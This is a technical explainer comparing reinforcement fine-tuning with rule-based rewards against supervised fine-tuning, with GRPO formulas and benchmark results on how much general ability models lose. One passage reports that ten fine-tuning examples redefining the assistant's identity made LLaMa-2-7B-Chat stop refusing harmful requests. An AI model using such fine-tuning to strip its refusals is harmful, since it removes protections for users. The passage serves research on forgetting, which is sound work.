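# Reinforcement fine-tuning with rule-based rewards compared with supervised fine-tuning: which better preserves a language model's general abilities?

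## What do the two training methods do, and what counts as losing an ability?

A large language model learns most of its abilities in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data so that it follows instructions, solves harder mathematics or uses software tools. Fine-tuning changes the weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, so a model that gets better at chemistry questions may get worse at writing code.

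Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a new skill by having the model imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and reinforces those that pass an automatic check. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT erodes a model's other abilities, while reinforcement learning leaves them largely intact. In response, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) attributed much of the erosion to how people set the learning rate and batch size. Most of the controlled experiments on either side use models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

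In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how neural networks that learn one thing after another can lose what they learned first. They called this catastrophic interference, though it is now usually called "catastrophic forgetting". OpenAI saw a milder version when it trained GPT-3 on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on the commonsense test HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation, and calls this an "alignment tax". Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced it. The scores fell during reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent a model from losing abilities.

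### Imitating examples and passing checks

For a given prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. An answer is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The base model, usually written π0, is the model before the fine-tuning under study, though in most of these experiments it has already had a round of instruction training.

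SFT takes an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … and adjusts the weights to lower

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If the model gives the three tokens of a short example answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the token with probability 0.1. The model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, never from text it generated itself.

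The examples can come from another model instead of people. Chen and colleagues generated theirs with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and kept only the correct ones. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write up to 16 solutions per problem and kept one that reached the right answer.

RLVR scores answers with a rule r(x, y) that a program can apply, so it needs no example answers. The rule typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training raises the average reward of the answers the model produces. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. It ignores the working, so a flawed derivation that reaches the correct answer still receives the full reward. For code, the program runs the model's code against unit tests, which check that a given input yields the expected output. A format check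 may test whether a reply uses only lowercase letters or puts its answer between the required tags. Most of the comparisons use the GRPO algorithm, which samples several answers per prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

In the older method that produced the alignment tax, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to predict which answers people will like. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes RLVR as the same loop with a verification function in place of the reward model. In both methods, the reward only scores a finished answer, whereas an SFT example specifies every token of one particular answer, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

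### On-policy data and KL divergence

Training data is on-policy if the model being trained has just generated it, and off-policy if it comes from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. RLVR is on-policy or close to it in these comparisons, and ordinary SFT is off-policy. The distinction is a matter of degree, because answers a model wrote before training began gradually become less typical of it as its weights change.

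To say how far fine-tuning has moved a model, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and the order matters. Take a question that the base model answers in wording A half the time and in wording B the other half. After fine-tuning it uses A 99% of the time. With natural logarithms,

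KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(π‖π0) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

If the probability of B shrinks towards zero, KL(π0‖π) grows without limit, while KL(π‖π0) levels off at about 0.69. So KL(π0‖π) is large when the new model almost never does something the base model often did, and KL(π‖π0) is large when the new model often does something the base model almost never did. To estimate either quantity, a researcher has to sample answers from the distribution written first.

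"Forward KL" usually means KL(target‖model) and "reverse KL" means KL(model‖target). Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the distribution of example answers, since the two differ only by a constant. Reinforcement learning corresponds to a reverse KL, but, as Lambert points out, the equivalence is exact only when the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, and many RLVR recipes leave that penalty out. Shenfeld and colleagues also use "forward KL" for KL(π0‖π), where π0 is the base model rather than the training target, so "KL from the base model" is a safer name for that quantity.

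### Gain, drop and the retention tests

Chen and colleagues score a fine-tuning run with two numbers. Write A(π, T) for the accuracy of model π on task T. Then, with T the trained task and T₁, …, T_M the others,

gain = A(π, T) − A(π0, T)

drop = (1/M) Σⱼ [A(π0, Tⱼ) − A(π, Tⱼ)].

The gain and the drop are both in percentage points, and a negative drop means that the other abilities improved on average. Neither number means much alone, because training with a learning rate of zero gives a drop of zero but also no gain.

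The "other tasks" are standard benchmarks, and the same handful recurs throughout this literature.

| Test | What it covers | How scoring works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | Choice among given options |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense: the most plausible way for a passage to continue | Choice among given options |
| WinoGrande | Working out which noun a sentence refers to | Choice among given options |
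| TruthfulQA | Factual accuracy where popular misconceptions are tempting | Choice among given options |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a length limit | A program checks each instruction |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | The code runs against tests |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Exact match on the final answer |
| WildJailbreak | Safe behaviour when a prompt tries to trick the model | Another model judges the reply |
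| WildGuardTest | Refusing harmful requests | Another model judges the reply |

Shenfeld and colleagues use the first six. Chen and colleagues use MATH, the two safety tests, and whichever of their own training tasks (IFEval, MMLU and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown) the model is not currently learning. They include safety because earlier work had found that fine-tuning often weakens it.

An average can hide how unevenly losses are spread across tests, as in a run by Joshi and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use by SFT, with a fairly high learning rate. Tool-use accuracy rose from 41.24% to 67.35%, while the mean of the first six tests in the table fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. Scores fell by 33 points on IFEval, 17 on HumanEval and 12 on TruthfulQA, but by only about one on MMLU, and they rose by two on WinoGrande. Testing only MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande would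 have shown almost no change.

Averaging also lets an improvement on one test offset a loss on another. *InstructReplay* (2026) avoids this by counting only declines, so that each test contributes max(0, score before − score after). It also reports the largest single decline. For the tool-use run, this method would give 11.1 instead of 10.7, with a largest decline of 33. The difference is small because only WinoGrande improved, but it would be large for a run that improved scores on half the tests and lowered them on the rest.

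Gains and losses also cancel out within a single test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after. A model's overall score can rise despite such losses. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the model OpenR1-7B scores 56.6% on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its base model, yet it gives wrong answers to some questions that the base model got right, and these make up 9.2% of the benchmark.

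Some of those reversals will be due to chance, because a model that samples its answers changes a few of them between any two runs. For multiple-choice tests, Harmon and colleagues subtract the reversals expected from guessing alone. With k options, the expected share of questions is (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after), or 2% when accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%.

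Training itself adds noise to benchmark scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran one SFT recipe for Greek reasoning three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions. Averages over a suite of tests seem steadier. The six-test mean for the tool-use configurations of Joshi and colleagues had a standard deviation below 0.7 points across three seeds. A ten-point drop in such a mean is therefore well outside the noise, but a change of a few points on one benchmark, from one run, is hard to interpret.

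### What a lower score can mean

A lower score may mean that the knowledge is gone from the weights, that it is still there but the usual prompt no longer brings it out, or that the model gave the right answer in a form the scoring program cannot read. The drop formula does not distinguish between these cases.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates lost knowledge from knowledge a model still has but can't access. The researchers trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The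 retraining questions did not contain the facts being tested, so correct answers had to come from knowledge the model had kept. Accuracy recovered to almost 100% when the model was retrained after those 150 steps, and to 96% when it was retrained at the end of training on the new people. Only a few points of the roughly 90-point fall were therefore due to lost knowledge.

The same thing happens with safety behaviour. After training on ten examples that redefined the assistant's identity, LLaMa-2-7B-Chat went from refusing every harmful request in a test to refusing none. Training on ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. Whether an ability is hidden or erased makes no practical difference to a user until someone repairs the model, but here the repair took only ten examples.

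Hidden knowledge can even resurface without further training on it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a transformer only on facts about new invented people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly and permanently declined. A single measurement partway through would not have distinguished the initial collapse from the later decline. The facts were synthetic and in a tidy format, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a drop on a benchmark such as HumanEval is recoverable in the same way.

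A model's score can also fall because the scorer cannot extract its answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching scorer failed to extract any answer from 94.1% of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM's MMLU replies, compared with 1.2% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning can cause this problem. When Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues corrected their scorer in *CRMA* (2026), a 22.4-point loss in grade-school mathematics shrank to 10.2 points. Tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options avoid the problem because the model writes nothing, but for the same reason they cannot detect when a model has stopped writing usable answers.

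A formatting failure can also be a real loss of ability. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a test in which mathematics problems come with an extra condition on the reply, such as using only lowercase letters. SFT raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the conditions. It solved one problem about polynomial remainders correctly but wrote the remainder as a capital R. This counts as a lost ability because the user had asked for lowercase and the base model was better at complying. If the lowercase rule had existed only in the scoring program, the capital R would have been a measurement error.

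## How does a GRPO update differ from a supervised update?

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics. GRPO is a version of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs less memory and computation. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* still took its rewards from a learned reward model rather than a fixed rule.

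### One training step

For each prompt x, the model writes a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G, and the rule gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = [rᵢ − mean(r)] / std(r).

Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The advantages always add up to zero, so each answer with the rarer outcome gets a larger weight. If seven of the eight answers were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one would have −2.65.

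Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour as well.

The trainer then adjusts the weights to raise this objective, averaged over prompts:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[wᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }.

- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and t runs over those tokens.
- wᵢₜ is the probability that the current model π gives to token t, divided by the probability that π_old gave it. π_old is the model as it stood when it wrote the answers.
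- clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) keeps w within the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.
- Dᵢₜ is an estimate, at that token, of KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the base model π0.
- β sets how much the KL penalty counts. Setting it to zero removes the penalty.

The ratio w starts at 1 because the model has not changed since it generated the answers. If the trainer makes only one update before sampling fresh answers, clipping has no effect. DeepSeekMath used this schedule, and so did *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies comparing GRPO with SFT. Other recipes reduce sampling by making several updates per batch. The later updates are slightly off-policy, and clipping limits them. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and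 a token in a wrong answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limit resets with every batch, so many small changes can still move the model far from its starting point.

Only the KL penalty refers back to a fixed starting point. DeepSeekMath estimates it at each token as

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

which is zero when the two models agree on the token's probability and positive otherwise. In the gradient, the penalty adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to the token's advantage. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, a token that has become twice as likely as in the reference model gets a correction of −0.02, which is tiny beside an advantage of 1.73. A token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability gets +0.36, though the model will seldom write such a token and so seldom receive the correction.

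Another limit of the penalty is that the trainer computes it on the current task's data, as Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. A run on mathematics problems penalises drift in how the model answers those problems, which doesn't guarantee that its translation or coding stays the same.

### When all the answers agree

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Some implementations, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The question then affects the update only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

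SFT still raises the probability of the example answer's tokens whether the model already solves the question every time or never does. Even if the model reliably reaches the right number in its own wording, SFT trains it towards the example's wording, and the updates fade only as the probability of those exact words approaches 1.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how much each group contributes. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, one question's update is

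σ × (average gradient of the correct answers − average gradient of the wrong ones),

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the same number that appears in the denominator of the advantage. With k correct answers it equals √(k(G−k))/G. It is largest, at 0.5, for an even split, and zero for a unanimous group.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, that is 81% for groups of four, 66% for groups of eight and 4% for groups of 64. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, but the retention studies use far fewer. Zhang and colleagues used four, and *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used eight. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems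 with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. In such a run, a large part of the training set does not change the model at any given moment, which is one way RLVR is gentler than SFT on the same questions.

The rule's design also affects whether a group of answers produces a gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained vision-language models on nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which the base models never solved. Rewarding only complete solutions would have given almost no gradient at the start. Their rule also gave partial credit for each correctly placed piece, so failed answers could still earn different rewards.

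Partial credit can have odd effects because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Lai and colleagues gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is also badly formatted, seven rewards are 0.1 and one is 0. The advantages are then 0.38 and −2.65, the same as for seven correct answers and one wrong one. A question far beyond the model's ability can therefore produce a full-sized update that teaches only formatting.

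### The two gradients side by side

Both methods move the weights along gradients of log-probabilities. With one update per batch, so that clipping drops out, DeepSeekMath's formulas become

SFT: average over examples (x, y\*) of (1/|y\*|) Σₜ 1 × ∇ log π(y\*ₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The GRPO gradient is the average, over prompts x and responses yᵢ sampled from π, of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [Aᵢ + β(π_ref/π − 1)] × ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens).

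Chen and colleagues list three differences between them: where the answers come from, the advantage weight, and the KL penalty.

SFT can raise the probability of an answer that the model would write once in a million attempts, because the training data supplies the answer. GRPO acts directly only on answers that the model itself samples, and a group of eight samples will almost never include one that rare.

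The weight in SFT is always 1, so every update raises the probability of the training example, and alternatives become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. In GRPO the weight varies with the group and is often negative, so an update can directly lower the probability of a wrong answer that the model has just produced.

The KL penalty is the least essential of the three, because a trainer can remove it from GRPO by setting β to zero or add a similar term to SFT.

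Researchers can also change these ingredients separately. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a checker removes the wrong ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest, so a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of 0. DeepSeekMath compared a version that samples all its answers from the starting model with an online version that samples them from the model as it trains. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two had similar mathematics scores at first, but the online version pulled clearly ahead later, once the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO scored higher than both. Chen and colleagues tested retention separately and attribute it to the on-policy answers.

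### REINFORCE, the simpler ancestor

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. It multiplies each answer's gradient by the raw reward:

r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), with y sampled from π.

With rewards of 0 and 1, basic REINFORCE gives the two correct answers in the example a weight of 1 and the six wrong ones a weight of 0. This is the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled at every step.

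Its weakness is noise, since the gradient depends heavily on which answers happen to come up. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. Averaged over the model's own answers, ∇ log π(y | x) is zero, because

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting any b that doesn't depend on the answer therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged while making individual steps less erratic. With the group mean as the baseline, the weights in the example become 0.75 and −0.25. A method called RLOO instead compares each answer with the average of the other seven, which gives 0.86 and −0.29. These are the same weights multiplied by 8/7, so adjusting the learning rate can cancel the difference.

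When GRPO trains on the model's own answers, subtracting the mean reward gives some answers negative weights but doesn't change the average direction of the update. The proof of this doesn't apply to answers from another source, because the gradients of their log-probabilities no longer average to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, however, does change how much each question counts.

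### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

Three well-known variants change different parts of the objective. The table applies each method to the group with two correct answers out of eight.

| Method | Weight on correct and wrong answers | Division by length | Clipping | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE (basic form) | 1 and 0 | None | None | None |
| GRPO | 1.73 and −0.58 | By each answer's own length | Per token, often 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes, though many recipes omit it |
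| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 and −0.25 | By a constant | Per token, as in GRPO | None |
| DAPO | 1.73 and −0.58 | By the group's total length | Per token, 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
| GSPO | 1.73 and −0.58 | By each answer's own length | Per answer, 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Left out of the published formula for brevity |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both of GRPO's divisions distort training. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, dividing by length makes the penalty on each token ten times smaller in the longer one. Among wrong answers, training therefore favors long ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy.

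The other division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group with half its answers correct moves a GRPO model 1.5 times as far as a group with one correct answer in eight, if the gradients are otherwise alike. Without the division, the factor is 2.3. The practical effect can be small. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO, against 52.6% in one run with the standard method. Dr. GRPO's average lead is smaller than the difference between its two seeds.

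*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but changes most other parts of GRPO. It raises the upper clipping limit to give unlikely tokens a little more room, which is meant to counter a tendency for the model's answers to become nearly identical. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. DAPO also discards unanimous groups, keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, and penalises answers that run too long. With Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the full recipe reached 50%. Discarding unanimous groups was the last change added and accounted for eight of the 20 points gained.

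GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is the work of the Qwen team at Alibaba. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that GRPO applies a separate ratio to every token although the reward belongs to the whole answer. GSPO uses one ratio per answer,

sᵢ = [π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)]^(1/|yᵢ|),

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it keeps or clips the answer as a whole. The motive was stability in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the sub-networks handling a given answer, which made the token ratios jump about. The ratio itself may matter less than the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio as a weight, kept the clipping, and got learning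 curves that mostly overlapped. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and GSPO's gradient is identical to GRPO's.

### Which variants people use, and what is known about retention

Researchers were using all of these methods in 2026. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses GRPO without a KL penalty to train a model to use tools in mathematics. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses GSPO to train models that review scientific papers and answer reviewers. These are individual research projects, so they don't show which variant is most common or which the largest laboratories use.

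Phan and colleagues warn that weakening or removing the KL penalty, as recent pipelines for training reasoning often do, may worsen forgetting. The usual arguments for removing it have little to do with retention. Liu and colleagues note that the penalty keeps a model where a learned reward model is accurate, which isn't a concern when the reward is a fixed rule, and that removing the penalty saves memory. The DAPO team argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

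Most of the evidence on whether models retain their general abilities concerns plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, and Lai and colleagues tested RLOO and ReMax, a related method whose baseline is the reward for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. The papers that introduced Dr. GRPO and DAPO evaluated them only on mathematics, and the GSPO paper tested only mathematics and programming, so none of the three shows how its method affects a model's other abilities.

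## What do direct comparisons of the two methods find?

The studies that measure both gains in the new skill and losses in other abilities consistently find that RLVR damages other abilities far less than SFT does. Their findings are less consistent on which method teaches the new skill better.

### Language models learning one new skill

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. Both methods used the same prompts. For SFT, the example solutions came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and from OpenAI's GPT-4o in chemistry. For RLVR, they used GRPO with the Dr. GRPO loss, a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, many more than the other retention studies did.

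The researchers trained many models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new skill against its average score on six general tests. A run is on its method's Pareto frontier if no other run of that method scores at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one. Suppose three SFT runs score 60%, 66% and 63% on the new skill, and 64%, 59% and 57% on the general tests. The third run is off the frontier because the second beats it on both. The first two are on it, since choosing either over the other means a lower score on one axis. Comparing the two methods' frontiers shows how much general ability each method loses to reach a given accuracy on the new skill, using the best settings the search found.

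Shenfeld and colleagues drew the curves by fitting an exponential function to the runs within two points of the frontier. They tried 80 combinations of settings for SFT and only ten for RLVR. Runs can reach the frontier through luck as well as good settings, so the larger number of attempts should, if anything, have helped SFT.

As accuracy on the new skill rose, scores on old abilities stayed nearly flat with RLVR but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new skill came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities while accuracy on the new skill was moderate, but quickly lost them as that accuracy neared its maximum. The same pattern appeared in OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can in simulation and tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

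Using a larger model did not prevent SFT from reducing general ability. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost substantial general ability in reaching high accuracy on the chemistry questions, although the larger ones started from higher scores. The researchers repeated only the SFT runs at these sizes, so this result doesn't establish how large RLVR's advantage is at 14 billion parameters.

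Chen and colleagues tested more models and tasks, but used fixed training settings instead of searching for a frontier. They trained four instruction-tuned models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion). Each model learned instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The training sets had 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, and each run went through its set twice. GRPO used groups of five answers and a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

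The table gives the gain and drop for the two larger models, in percentage points (a negative drop is an improvement).

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
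| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO led to a smaller drop than SFT in all six rows. Training Llama on MMLU with SFT lowered its average score on the other tests by about three and a half points for every point it gained on MMLU. Training it with GRPO raised its MMLU score more and caused no measurable drop on the other tests.

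The gains are more evenly matched. GRPO produced larger gains in three rows, including both Countdown rows, where its lead was very large. SFT gained slightly more on Qwen's MMLU run and about seven points more on IFEval with both models. For Qwen, SFT's extra 7.2 points on IFEval came with 5.4 extra points of average loss elsewhere, which might be an acceptable trade-off for a product that depends on following instructions. For Llama, a similar advantage came with 24.4 extra points of loss.

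The two smaller models showed the same pattern, with average drops of 6.2 to 29.5 points after SFT and at most 1.6 after GRPO. The model family seems to matter more than size. Averaged over the three tasks, SFT lowered scores by 26 and 34 points for the two Llama models and by about 16 points for each of the two Qwen models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models were trained with a learning rate 20 times higher.

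Chen and colleagues also found that, in SFT on the model's own earlier answers, a lower learning rate reduced the damage but left the model short of the same target accuracy, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that careful tuning cannot close the gap.

### Models that read images

Lai and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes both pictures and text. It learned seven question-answering tasks one after another, without revisiting earlier data. The tasks covered school science, text in photographs, pictures taken by blind people, everyday scenes, geometry, medical slides and computer-generated objects. They then tested the final model on three benchmarks not used in training. MMMU has university-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is a harder, text-only version of MMLU with ten options per question, and POPE tests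 whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture.

They ran each test both with a prompt to reason first and with a prompt to answer directly. They also trained one SFT model on all seven tasks at once, to separate the effect of SFT from that of learning tasks in sequence.

| Test and prompt | Base model | SFT in sequence | SFT on all tasks at once | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
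| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 39.9 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 30.1 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.2 |

SFT lowered scores by 12 points on MMMU and nearly 17 on MMLU-Pro with the reasoning prompt, while GRPO slightly raised both. Training on all the tasks at once prevented much of the drop on MMMU but little of the drop on MMLU-Pro, so training on the tasks one after another was not the main cause of the MMLU-Pro drop.

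Part of the drop in scores after SFT seems to come from a change in how the model answers. Asking the base model to reason first added 3.4 points on MMMU and 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, but after SFT in sequence, the same request added only 0.2 and 0.5. This is probably because the training sets supply short reference answers, and a model trained to imitate them stops working through problems even when the prompt asks it to. The drop on MMLU-Pro is still large with direct prompts, at 9.9 points, compared with 16.9 when the prompt asks for reasoning.

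ReMax is an exception to the claim that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities. With the reasoning prompt it lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, nearly as much as SFT on all tasks at once. With direct prompts it improved on all three tests, so it too seems to have lost the benefit of reasoning more than the underlying knowledge.

After training on seven tasks in sequence, GRPO had an average accuracy of 60.0% on those tasks, compared with 54.0% for SFT. SFT on all seven tasks at once averaged 62.9%. On science questions, the first task, SFT's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence, while GRPO's fell from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0%. Lai and colleagues found that final accuracy on each task was, on average, 10.4 points below the model's best for SFT and 2.3 points below it for GRPO.

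SFT ended with higher scores than GRPO on the last two tasks, which the model had the least time to forget. On the medical slides, the base model scored 21.8%, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO reached 41.3%. GRPO gained about half as much as SFT on this task, which relies on specialist knowledge. Its higher overall average comes from keeping earlier skills.

The geometry scores show how much the form of the answers can affect such a comparison. The base model scored 37.7%, GRPO 38.4% and SFT 20.2%. SFT on all tasks at once scored 18.1%, even though its training data included geometry. When Lai and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but without the reasoning prompt, it scored only 23.8%, so most of RLVR's apparent advantage on this task came from letting the model write out its working.

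They repeated the comparison on smaller sets of tasks with other models. They taught the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grade-school mathematics and then questions from medical licensing exams. After the medical training, the model scored 84.2% on mathematics with GRPO and 71.3% with SFT. When they reversed the order, it finished with a medical score of 60.7% with GRPO and 49.6% with SFT. The effect is therefore not limited to image tasks. However, all these figures come from single runs, so GRPO's rise of 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro is too small to count as an improvement.

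### Does training on mathematics help or harm everything else?

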